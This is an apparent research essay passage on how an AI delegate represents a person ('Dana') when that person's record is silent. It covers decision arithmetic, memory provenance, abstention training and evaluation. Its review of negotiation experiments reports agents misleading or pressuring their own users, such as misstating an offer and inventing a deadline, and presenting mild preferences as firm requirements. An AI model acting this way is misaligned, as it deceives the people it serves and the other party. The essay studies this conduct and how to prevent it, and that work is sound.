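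An operator could tell the assistant to speak only from the record. Every statement would have a source that someone can check, and nobody would have to trust the model's estimate of what Dana thinks. The assistant can still miss an email or quote one that is out of date, but Dana can trace such mistakes. However, Dana loses influence over questions the record doesn't cover. If a new bidder has a history of late deliveries, the assistant can quote Dana's old complaint about another supplier, but it can't suggest that Dana would object again.

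Another policy is to give the best guess in Dana's voice. Its defenders can argue that human agents fill in unstated details all the time, and that a person whose delegate keeps deferring has little say in anything. Hedging may also weaken the person's position, since the agents in Anthis and colleagues' simulations had more influence when they stated preferences in numbers. The policy works well when the person sees the guess before anybody else does, as with a communication aid, or when a mistake hardly matters. But the audience can't tell a guess from a decision, so they can't judge how much to rely on what the AI says.

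The assistant could also ask first. Only Dana can give an answer that is really Dana's, and if Dana has never thought about June, asking gives Dana a chance to. Human representatives generally have a duty to consult when they can. But questions take time and interrupt Dana's leave, and an assistant that asks about everything saves Dana little work. Someone who gets thirty such questions a day may also start approving them without reading them.

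An operator doesn't have to pick one policy for every question. Some simple arithmetic shows when each makes sense.

### A rule for choosing

Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, *b* the benefit if it is right, *c* the cost if it is wrong, and *d* the cost of declining. A flat answer presents the guess as though it were Dana's known position. On average:

value of a flat answer = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

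Declining is worth −*d*, so the flat answer is better when *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > −*d*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p* × (*b* + *c*) > *c* − *d*, and therefore:

*p* > (*c* − *d*) ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does no harm, a guess is worth making when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the guess has to be more than 90% likely to be right. If silence does more harm than a wrong answer, any guess is better than silence. This is roughly true for someone who speaks through a device and can delete a bad suggestion with one action, but can't get back a missed turn in the conversation.

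Suppose Dana's assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Dana would accept June. A correct "yes" has a benefit of 1. A wrong one has a harm of 9, because the supplier may hire staff and Dana's team may have to break a promise. If the assistant labels its answer as a guess, the supplier will plan around it less firmly and hold off on hiring, so the benefit falls to 0.6 and the harm of an error falls to 3. Asking Dana subtracts 0.5 for interruption and delay, but the reply is worth the full 1, whether it is yes or no.

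| Response | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flat answer: "Dana accepts June" | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 | −2.0 |
| Labelled inference: "Dana hasn't commented, but my guess is yes" | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 3 | −0.48 |
| Ask Dana and get a reply | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decline when the supplier can wait (*d* = 0) | −0 | 0 |
| Decline when the supplier can't wait (*d* = 1) | −1 | −1 |

These numbers are illustrative, and other cases would need different ones. With these, asking is best if Dana can be reached, unless *p* is above 0.95. If Dana can't be reached, the assistant should decline when the harm from declining, *d*, is below 0.48, and give a labelled guess when it is above. If the supplier can wait for Dana's return, declining scores 0, which is better than the guess's −0.48. If the supplier will give the slot to another customer tomorrow, declining scores −1, so the labelled guess is better.

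The assistant often won't know whether Dana will reply in time. If the penalty for declining is 1, it can ask her and give a labelled guess if no reply comes. This is better than guessing straight away if the chance of a timely reply is above about one in three.

An assistant that is unsure of *p* also has a reason to label its guess. Even if Dana were certain to accept June, the label would lose only 0.4, because the answer would be worth 0.6 instead of 1. At *p* = 0.7, omitting the label loses 1.52. The unlabelled answer is better only when *p* is above about 0.94, and at that point the record leaves little doubt.

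### What the calculation leaves out

The probability *p* is the hardest number to estimate. Every drop of 0.1 in *p* lowers the value of the flat answer by 1. If the assistant puts *p* at 0.96 when it is 0.7, it will choose the flat answer over asking, expecting to gain 0.6, and will lose 2.0 on average. A digital twin's average accuracy is a poor substitute for *p* because it hides large errors about people who differ from the majority. A model's own account of how much it made up isn't reliable either. Dana's past decisions are better evidence, but the fact that Dana accepted seven of ten earlier deadlines may mean little if the June deadline is much tighter.

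Labels also get lost. The supplier might tell a colleague "Dana's fine with June", and the colleague might put it in a schedule. Each time the label disappears, the labelled guess turns into a flat answer worth −2.0. If *q* is the chance of that happening:

value of a labelled inference = −0.48 − 1.52 × *q*

When declining has a penalty of 1, the labelled guess is therefore better than silence only if *q* is below about 34%. A guess in a private email might meet that condition, but one read out at a meeting with brief minutes might not. Even people who have seen a notice can forget it, as the judge in *State v. Horcasitas* seems to have done when he took a scripted speech as the victim's own view.

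Some attributions may be wrong to make, however likely they are to be accurate. If the AI invents Dana's acceptance and she would have accepted, the formula gives it full credit, even though she never agreed to anything and lost the chance to bargain. An operator could subtract a fixed penalty for speaking without authority, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh the lack of Dana's consent. Anyone who thinks a promise needs the promiser's agreement will want to rule out such statements before applying the formula. The formula also adds Dana's gains to the supplier's losses, as though one could make up for the other.

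A workable rule therefore puts a few steps around the calculation:

1. Search the record properly. If it settles the question and the audience is entitled to know, answer from it.
2. Never supply a missing promise, vote or consent. Only the person, or someone they have authorised, can give those.
3. If the person can reply before the answer is needed, ask.
4. If not, give a labelled inference when the record offers real grounds for one and silence would do more harm on average than the guess.
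5. Otherwise decline, and add that the silence doesn't mean agreement.

The assistant could tell a supplier who can't wait for an answer about June that it expects Dana to agree, as long as it makes clear that this isn't an acceptance.

### When asking goes wrong

The calculation assumed that asking produces a correct answer. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what happens when an AI agent can consult the person it bargains for. They ran seven negotiation games 11,200 times across eight models. In some runs, the agent worked alone from a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could ask the user questions privately, and the user had to approve the final deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

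Agents that could consult a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain was about half as large, 7.0%, when the user answered questions only at the start, which supports having Dana's assistant go through likely questions before the leave starts. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so the content of the replies mattered.

The gain was 35.8% in a simple game about the price of one item, but there was no significant gain in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. The agents working alone had their users' complete preferences in the prompt, so the experiment shows that consultation can improve a negotiation even when the record is complete. It didn't measure how much more consultation helps when something is missing.

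Consulting the user had a drawback that the 0.5 in the Dana example doesn't include. Agents with a user present made misleading or improper statements to the other side about twice as often as agents without one, and in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured their own user. One agent told its user that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Agents behaved this way even when the user sent only neutral messages, and the behaviour was not associated with better payouts.

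If Dana's assistant asks whether June is acceptable but gets the price wrong, Dana's "yes" doesn't approve the supplier's actual terms. The assistant should forward the supplier's own words along with any summary. It also shouldn't set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, since Dana may be on a plane.

### How Habermolt's agents judged their own memory

Habermolt is a real test of letting a system decide when it knows enough. An agent acting on its own joins a debate only if it judges that its memory of the user is sufficient. In terms of the rule, the agent estimates whether *p* is high enough and stays out if it isn't. If a user sends the agent to a particular debate, it first interviews the user about the topic, which is close to a policy of asking.

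In May 2026 Low and colleagues compared opinions that agents wrote from memory with opinions that followed an interview. For each debate they measured how alike the opinions were using cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when two texts are nearly the same in content. The opinions written from memory were more alike, averaging 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In the most extreme debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that debate had what the researchers called a substantial memory of their user.

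The model probably supplied its own usual view of AI safety where it had little information, much as digital twins drift towards the opinions of the underlying model. People who use such a site might well agree about AI safety, but that alone is unlikely to make 36 of them start with the same four words. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the cause probably isn't the habits of a single model.

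Longer memories didn't help either. Agents with longer profiles gave opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's, with a rank correlation of 0.15 between length and similarity. This makes sense if most of a profile is irrelevant to the question. A memory also counted as "substantial" at only 200 characters, or about two short sentences. Dana's 400 emails would far exceed that without mentioning June.

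Low and colleagues caution that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithful representation, since an opinion can be unusual and still misrepresent its user. People with longer profiles may also be a narrower group with more similar views. The comparison can't show whether the problem comes from the interview, the writing of the opinion, the choice of what to remember or the choice of which debates to join. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 from memory, and users who complete an interview may have stronger views than those who don't. A direct test would show users each opinion their agent had written and ask whether they held it.

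Even so, the results are good evidence against relying on an agent's own sense that it knows enough. Habermolt's instructions for writing opinions made the problem worse by forcing agents to either give a flat answer or decline. Agents had to state a clear position in the first sentence, and the prompt banned hedging words such as "however". An agent without a clear signal in the profile could say "I don't have a clear position on this", but not "my user would probably support this, because of something they told me about taxes".

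The site's other protection is that users can correct an opinion afterwards. In principle this makes a wrong guess less harmful, which justifies guessing on weaker evidence. But only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, despite a weekly email that pointed each user to a risky statement. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some probably never looked. An operator who assumes that users will fix mistakes will therefore set *c* too low. Correcting the agent's memory affects only future debates, so the user has to find and fix similar statements in past debates by hand.

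### Wording a guess

Users made few corrections, but several of these weakened claims that were too strong. One user changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another replaced "always" with "generally" and added an exception for national security. In these cases, the agent had the right subject and roughly the right side but overstated how firmly the person held the view.

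Agents in negotiations can make the same mistake deliberately. Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for an agent presenting a user's mild preference to the other side as a fixed requirement. If Dana once wrote "I'd rather not start before July", and the assistant tells the supplier "Dana can't start before July", it has invented a constraint. This may get Dana a better deal, but the supplier might also walk away from a deal Dana would have accepted.

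The choice between first and third person matters most when the assistant doesn't know. On Habermolt, "I don't have a clear position on this" appears under the user's opinion and reads as if the user is undecided, when they may have a strong view that the agent never heard about. "I have no record of Dana's position" avoids this because it describes only the record. A guess about June also needs the third person, since "I'd probably accept" would sound like Dana speaking.

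Mourners in the Colorado study liked the third person less. It also takes more words, which matters to someone who speaks through a device. The first person is fine when the person the AI speaks for will approve the message before it goes out, since approving it makes the words theirs.

When the assistant labels a statement as an inference, it should also give its grounds, so that the audience can judge them instead of having to trust the assistant. If it tells a supplier that Dana would probably accept a June deadline, it should add that Dana agreed to similar deadlines on two earlier projects. A supplier who knows that those projects were half the size can then give the guess less weight, which the assistant might not have known to do. The assistant should also mention evidence against the guess, such as an email in which Dana called the team overstretched, so that the supplier doesn't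 mistake a one-sided case for a neutral report.

The assistant's wording should match its evidence. "Dana said" should introduce something Dana said, preferably with a date. "Dana usually" fits a pattern in several decisions, and "Dana would probably" fits a prediction. The assistant can easily mix these up when it summarises. For example, it might turn "Dana said the summer was wide open" into "Dana said June would be fine", which presents an inference as a quotation. Putting the statement and the inference in separate sentences helps: "In January, Dana wrote that the summer was wide open. I'd guess from this that June would suit, but the project has doubled in size since."

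The position of the label also matters, because people copy single sentences. In "Dana would accept June. Please note that this is an estimate", someone can copy the first sentence without the warning. The warning is harder to drop from "My guess is that Dana would accept June". With the figures used earlier, the labelled guess would again be better than silence if a change of wording cut the chance of losing the label from one half to one quarter.

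### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and shouldn't convey more or less confidence than it has. It should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party, even though it doesn't represent their interests. Telling Dana's supplier that Dana had accepted June would break the rule against deception, even if it helped Dana.

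Role-play is a limited exception to the honesty rules. Askell and colleagues apply them to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own views. Claude isn't deceiving a user when it plays a character at their request. The supplier, however, thinks the email is from Dana or reports what Dana decided, so the exception doesn't apply. A memorial bot is a harder case. The woman who heard the story about the scarf knew she was talking to a bot and that its voice was a performance, but she couldn't tell whether the story came from her memories, her grandmother's life or the model.

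The constitution's example of a persona, "Aria from TechCorp", is invented. A business may have Claude use such a name, but it can't have Claude claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution also warns against helping anyone make defamatory claims about real people, and against playing a controversial figure in a way that could be hurtful. An assistant that invents a polite opinion for an ordinary project manager does neither, so the general duty of honesty has to cover that case.

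Anthropic's constitution for Claude also warns against too much caution. It says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that Claude shouldn't check in more than necessary on simple tasks but should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Declining and asking therefore both have drawbacks. The constitution also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 suppliers asked about deadlines and each guess had a 70% chance of being right, stating every guess as fact would produce about 300 false acceptances.

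OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. Honesty under the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer. The model should use this context without overgeneralising from it or giving away private information, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

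In the passage closest to Dana's case, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says a model may consider how its user would feel after more thought, such as regretting an angry email, and may raise this with them. But it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about helping a user think, and the same distinction applies when a model speaks for that user to others. A 70% chance that Dana would accept June may be a good reason to ask Dana soon, or to tell the supplier what to expect, but Dana still hasn't accepted.

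Models don't always follow these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. When OpenAI tested several models against an earlier version, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Those scores cover the whole document, from tone to dangerous requests, so a model could score well and still invent an answer about June.

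## How can a system be built and trained to respect gaps?

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules, so an operator also needs ways to enforce them. Software around the model can control which statements about Dana the model may treat as known, and training can change how the model responds when nothing is known. The software is easier to inspect than training, and an operator can apply it to a real person's record without retraining the model. Most results on training come from fictional characters or exam-style questions.

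### One question, from search to reply

When the supplier asks whether Dana accepts a June deadline, a careful system could work through these steps:

1. It searches the whole record by keyword and by meaning, so that it finds "the end of Q2" as well as "June", and it logs which folders it searched.
2. A model turns each relevant passage into a short claim, such as "In January, Dana called the summer wide open", and stores the original words next to it.
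3. A separate check compares the claim with the passage and then with the question. Here the passage supports the claim, but the claim doesn't settle the question because it isn't about a deadline.
4. The system attaches provenance to each supported claim: the message, its date and its author.
5. If a claim settles the question and the supplier may see it, a model writes the reply from that claim alone. Otherwise the program returns "not known" and forwards the question to Dana.
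6. Dana's answer enters the record with its date.

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that works much like this. It saves the original text before a model derives any facts from it, then checks those facts against the text. Names, dates and amounts have to match exactly, so a July deadline can't turn into a June one. The check can't detect whether Dana was being sarcastic. As Joshi points out, provenance shows only that a source supports a claim, and the claim may still be false.

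Stored provenance also helps to find out why an answer is wrong. Joshi separates several causes, including a missed passage, a stored claim that its source doesn't support, a fact about the wrong person and an outdated fact. Sadki's copy of Karen Watkins had at least two of these problems, missed passages and outdated facts, and training the model better wouldn't have fixed either.

In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter design called MEMIR, which stores exact quotations, search cues and claims as different types of entry. Every claim must link to at least one quotation, and the answering model receives only claims and their attached evidence. If these don't answer the question, the model is instructed to return "insufficient evidence". When the correct response to a question about a long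 conversation was to abstain, MEMIR scored 37.5 out of 100, while five other memory systems scored between 5 and 25. All the systems used GPT-4.1-mini, so a newer model might do better. But MEMIR's low score shows that organising evidence well doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when evidence is missing.

### When the search finds nothing

Searching more can make invention more likely. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, including 300 about features newer than the documents they could search. Compared with no search, a single search made models more likely to admit that they didn't know in 38 of 40 configurations. When a model could judge the results and search up to twice more, it admitted this less often in 30 of the 40. The extra searches raised average accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5%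 to 69.3%.

This is a problem for a delegate because searching too little can also cause failures, as it did with Sadki's copy. One solution is to search widely but show the writing model only the passages that pass the support check. Otherwise, each extra search adds loosely related text that the model can use to build an answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), 65% of the answers that agents invented for unanswerable questions copied words from an irrelevant passage.

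That study also changed the search tool so it could reply that it had no answer. For three agents, based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 24.4% to 83.7%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 32.3%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the tool's refusal, and their abstention rate rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. The prompt instruction worked better for them but raised the rate only to 17.3%.

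An operator therefore shouldn't pass "not known" to the writing model as advice. The program can itself send the supplier a fixed sentence, or block any draft that makes a claim about June without a supporting passage.

The fixed sentence should describe the record. When asked about copper horse armour in the Minecraft test, Qwen3 32B said the game had no such item, but its documents were too old to include it. Dana's assistant would make the same mistake if it found no email about June and wrote "Dana hasn't agreed to June". *PassiveQA* (2026) trains a model to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. Its program selects the reason for a refusal before the model words it. The reason might be that the record doesn't cover the topic, or that it covers the topic but lacks the detail. In the second case, the assistant could tell the supplier that Dana's emails cover the project but not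 a June deadline.

### Keeping guesses apart from statements

Suppose the assistant guesses that Dana likes summer deadlines and saves "Dana prefers summer deadlines". The next time somebody asks about June, the search finds that sentence, the support check accepts it, and the reply cites the memory file. The assistant has used its own guess as evidence. The growing memory files in MirageBench show how many such guesses a system can accumulate.

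To prevent this, the system has to label each entry when it saves it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how AI agents keep track of evidence, distinguishes four kinds of memory. For Dana, they might look like this:

| Kind of memory | Example | How the assistant may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | The January email itself | Quote it with its date |
| Extracted fact | Dana called the summer "wide open" in January | Report it with its date |
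| Inferred memory | Dana probably likes summer deadlines, judging from two emails | Offer it only as a labelled inference |
| Revised memory | The project has since doubled in size, so the January remark may be out of date | Mention it alongside the remark |

The survey also recommends storing who or what wrote each entry, how it was derived and how it has changed. Many memory products don't keep enough of this information. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Mem0 loses the source when it updates a fact, and Memobase deletes its sources. That comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, which stores sourced facts separately from inferences it may later revise.

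The system also needs to record what Dana has seen. *Staying In Character* (2026) limits a fictional character's memory to what the character could know at a given point in a novel. If an email about a possible cancellation arrived in Dana's inbox during the leave, marking it "not yet read by Dana" would stop the assistant from using that news to describe how Dana feels.

Keeping every source reduces privacy. Joshi's design lets users delete the original evidence, and links from each derived fact to its source make it possible to find the facts that should be deleted with it. Without those links, the assistant could repeat a conclusion drawn from an email Dana had deleted.

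### AI YOU Town

*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype virtual town where digital twins talk to people and work on their users' behalf. The system builds a profile of each user with 22 fields, from age and occupation to personality traits and loneliness. Its prompt instructs the model to return null, a blank value, when a conversation gives too little evidence for a field. The model gives each field it does fill in a confidence score between 0 and 1.

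The system combines repeated observations of a numerical trait using a weighted average:

new estimate = (old estimate ÷ old variance + observation ÷ observation variance) ÷ (1 ÷ old variance + 1 ÷ observation variance)

Variance measures uncertainty, and an observation's variance is 1 minus its confidence, with a minimum of 0.001. Suppose the system rates Dana's extraversion at 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and a new remark suggests 0.9. The estimate rises to 0.79 if the remark's confidence is 0.9, but only to 0.59 if it is 0.1.

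This stops one weak remark from changing the profile much, but ten remarks with a confidence of 0.1 would also raise the estimate to 0.79. The formula treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence, even if they repeat the same joke or the model misreads them the same way. A delegate using this method would need to check that its observations were independent.

The system also reports a set of plausible ranges for each trait instead of a single score. It determines the size of these sets using conformal prediction, which checks the model against examples with known answers. Lin and colleagues aimed for the sets to contain the true value 90% of the time, and the sets contained it 92.1% to 97.6% of the time. These rates are averages, so the sets could still miss the true value much more often for people unlike those in the examples.

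The main benefit was better calibration. With GPT-5.4, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.109 to 0.071 on social media posts and from 0.326 to 0.214 on personal essays, compared with simply asking the model for scores. The personality estimates hardly improved, with the average error on the posts falling from 0.268 to 0.265.

Leaving fields blank is the most relevant feature for a delegate, but Lin and colleagues didn't measure how often the system did this when it should have. They measured accuracy on five personality traits and on separate tasks such as recognising emotions and scams. In another test, a model played eight fictional roles, and regularly updating a summary of the persona raised its faithfulness ratings from 3.61 to 4.48 out of 5. This result doesn't show that the profile is right, because a twin can also be faithful to a trait that the system invented.

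### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on example questions with good replies so that it produces similar ones. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train models to act as people such as Beethoven, Cleopatra and Julius Caesar. The training data included "protective experiences", scenes in which someone asks the character about things outside its world and the character responds with ignorance or confusion. These scenes were meant to keep the Beethoven character, for example, from explaining computer programming just because the underlying model could.

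A developer could make similar examples for a delegate, but a model may learn the wrong pattern from them. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to recognise when a robot lacked the visual evidence to answer a question. The models gave the same reply to the same question whatever the scene showed. Simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well, so the models had apparently learned which wordings tended to go with "I don't know".

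To avoid this, the developer should use each question at least twice, with different records, so that the model can do well only by reading the record. In one example, Dana's record contains an email accepting June, and the correct reply quotes it. In another, the email is missing, and the correct reply is that the record doesn't settle the matter. A third could include an email about July, so that the model learns to tell relevant evidence from similar but irrelevant material.

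Preference training uses pairs of replies. The developer marks "I have no record of Dana's view on June" as better than "Dana accepts June" when the email is missing, and prefers the quotation when the email is there. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, increases this margin:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)

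Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give the preferred reply and less likely to give the other. The pairs need to cover both situations, because if "I have no record" is always the preferred reply, the model can learn to say it all the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies and a scoring system rewards the better ones. One common method, GRPO, calculates:

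advantage = (reply's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four replies about June. Two state that Dana accepts, and each scores −1. The other two state that the record doesn't show whether Dana accepted, and each scores +1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so training makes the invented acceptances less likely and the other replies more likely. But if all four invent an acceptance, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. It helps to fine-tune the model first so that it gives a good reply at least sometimes.

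The reward should depend on the record, not on what Dana decides. If a developer scores replies against Dana's later answer and Dana says yes, an acceptance the model invented gets full marks. This teaches the model to guess, for the same reason ordinary accuracy tests do.

### Changing the model's internal signals

*Tell Me What You Don't Know* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tried to improve refusals without training. The study gave models playing fictional characters some questions that the characters could answer and others that they should challenge or decline. One such question asked Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, about Harry Potter's aunt. Others contained a false statement about Gandalf's own story or asked about an event he hadn't attended.

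Inside the models, questions from another story formed a clearly separate group, which the researchers call a rejection region. Questions with false details about the character's own story mostly overlapped with ordinary ones, and the models often answered them. The researchers then changed the models' internal activity in three steps:

1. For each layer of the model, they subtracted its activity on ordinary questions from its activity on questions it should refuse.
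2. They averaged these differences to get a "rejection direction" and removed the parts that varied too much from one pair of questions to another.
3. When a new question produced activity similar enough to this direction, they added more of it, pushing the model towards a refusal.

The researchers compared this method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. GPT-4o scored four small models on a scale from 0 to 2.

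| Method | Ordinary questions | Questions from another story | False details | Events the character missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Representation editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary questions, while editing left their scores on those questions almost unchanged. Editing's overall advantage was less certain. Both kinds of fine-tuning did about as well as editing on average when other AI judges scored one of the models, and full fine-tuning also did about as well in a human evaluation.

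The two hardest types of question are the most like those a delegate handles. For example, "Now that Dana has agreed to June, which week suits her?" contains a false detail about Dana's own life, with no mention of another world to give it away. All three methods still scored poorly on such questions. Editing can strengthen a warning signal, but it helps little when the model produces almost no signal to strengthen.

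### When rewards pull apart

A reply can be accurate but out of character, or convincing but invented. *MOA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) presents a method for training role-playing models on several goals at once. The method scores replies separately for basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona and style. At each training step, it gives the most weight to the score that is rising fastest above its recent trend, and it ignores replies that do well overall but badly on that score.

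The method improved one kind of restraint. In a test of whether a character answers questions within its knowledge and refuses others, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.67, compared with 0.49 after fine-tuning alone and 0.51 after ordinary GRPO. Character-LLM's method scored 0.24 when Liao and colleagues applied it to the same base model, but it was designed for specific famous characters. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which improved only from 0.51 to 0.53.

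The goals conflicted. When the researchers rewarded only knowledge of the persona, the first model scored 0.71 on this test. When they rewarded only style, it scored 0.46, lower than before this training.

The knowledge rubric, the instructions a judging model uses to score replies, also contains a conflict. On its five-point scale, a reply gets only 2 if it confidently answers a question about an attribute the persona description doesn't mention. This teaches the model being trained not to fill gaps in a profile. But to get 5, the reply must also not acknowledge being an AI, which teaches the model to stay in character.

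Both lessons make sense for a character in a game, but for Dana's assistant the second undermines the first. "I accept June" would lose marks for filling the gap, and "I'm Dana's AI assistant, and I have no record of an answer" would lose marks for breaking character. "I haven't made up my mind about June" satisfies both rules, but it also attributes an invented view to Dana, who may have decided weeks ago on the phone. A model trained this way could learn to say that Dana is undecided, instead of saying that Dana has agreed, when it has no record of an answer.

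The rubric also gives 0 for refusing a question the character should be able to answer, which helps prevent over-refusal. But it combines a 0-or-1 scale with the five-point one, so it's hard to tell how heavily the judge weighed each rule.

A rubric for a delegate should drop the immersion rule and give credit for saying plainly that an AI is speaking. It should also count style only if the reply passes the support check. If fluency, style and support have equal weight, a fluent, made-up reply in Dana's style scores 1, 1 and 0, the same total as an honest reply that is fluent and supported but doesn't sound like Dana.

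### Over-refusal and the effect of reasoning

A model that has learned to decline may do so too often. If it relies on an imperfect search, it will refuse some questions unnecessarily however well it is trained to decline. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the search missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions. If Dana's assistant had the same miss rate and could speak only from what it found, it would wrongly decline about one in eleven questions that the emails answer.

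Training models to reason at length can make them less likely to abstain from questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

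Newer results mostly agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with versions given only ordinary instruction training. Overall, the reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. In the Minecraft test, turning on reasoning without a search made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to say that they didn't know, and made none more likely. With a search, the effect varied from model to model. A delegate normally has a record to search, so its developer should test it with reasoning on and off before choosing a setting.

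Reasoning models often find the gap. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning. The researchers designed a reward that penalises reasoning after that point. In several small models, it improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%, and the models could still answer other questions.

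Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, got a similar improvement from a single example. They instructed one copy of a model to abstain when information was missing. They then had a second copy, without that instruction, work on an arithmetic problem that had no answer, and trained it to choose words more as the first copy would have. After ten updates, the second copy abstained more reliably across seven tests in mathematics, history and science. On two of the models, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples.

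This suggests that a developer could teach the general habit without using anybody's private messages. But a missing number in an arithmetic problem is much easier to notice than a missing opinion in 400 emails. The models in Hosseini and colleagues' study handled obvious gaps better than hidden ones.

### From fictional characters to real people

Developers have tried few of these methods on an identifiable person whose views somebody could check. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses real survey respondents' answers, but its prompt requires an answer even when the evidence is uncertain ("Provide exactly one answer per question").

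| Method | Who or what researchers tested it on | What remains untested for a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory with linked evidence (Joshi; Jin and colleagues) | Long conversations written for benchmarks | Whether it works on a real person's messages |
| AI YOU Town | Real people's posts and essays for personality, fictional roles for long conversations | Whether it leaves the right fields blank |
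| Digital personas | Real survey respondents | Any reply other than an answer |
| Character-LLM | Historical and fictional figures | Private people |
| Representation editing | Characters from novels | Private people and larger models |
| MOA | Invented personas | Honest disclosure that an AI is speaking |
| The two methods for reasoning models | Mathematics and general questions | Questions about a person's views |

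Fictional characters are convenient to study because a novel is a fixed record, so a researcher can look up whether Gandalf attended an event. Dana has views that don't appear in any email, and they may change next week. Dana is easier to represent in one respect, because the model wasn't trained on thousands of pages about Dana and so has less knowledge to withhold. But it can still fill gaps in what it knows about Dana with whatever a typical project manager would say.

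*Who are you?* (2026), a review of AI systems that imitate specific individuals, cites a comparison in which fine-tuning better captured a person's everyday chat style, while search and stored memory better captured their opinions and preferences. A developer could therefore use invented records and volunteers' records to teach the model to leave gaps open, and fine-tune it lightly on Dana's emails for style if Dana agrees. Dana's opinions would stay in a searchable record outside the model, where Dana could correct or delete them without retraining the model.

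## How can gap-handling be tested?

A test of Dana's assistant needs some questions with answers in Dana's record and some without. MirageBench counted only over-inference, so a model that just repeated the three facts it had about each user would have scored perfectly. If every question has an answer in the record, a model that always guesses looks best. Researchers have tried most parts of a better test separately, and a developer could combine them.

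### Testing with the person's help

Suppose Dana agrees to help test the assistant a few weeks before going on leave. The test could work like this:

1. The tester divides Dana's 400 emails, letting the assistant search 300 and holding back 100. Whole threads stay together, because a reply often quotes the message it answers.
2. The tester writes questions about matters in both parts. Two readers who see only the 300 emails decide which questions those emails settle. The rest count as unanswerable, even though Dana knows the answers.
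3. Dana answers every question before seeing any of the assistant's replies, and answers them again two weeks later.
4. The assistant replies to the same questions. It is free to answer, label a guess, ask or decline.
5. Dana judges whether each reply is true and whether it could have gone out in Dana's name. The two readers judge whether the 300 emails support it.

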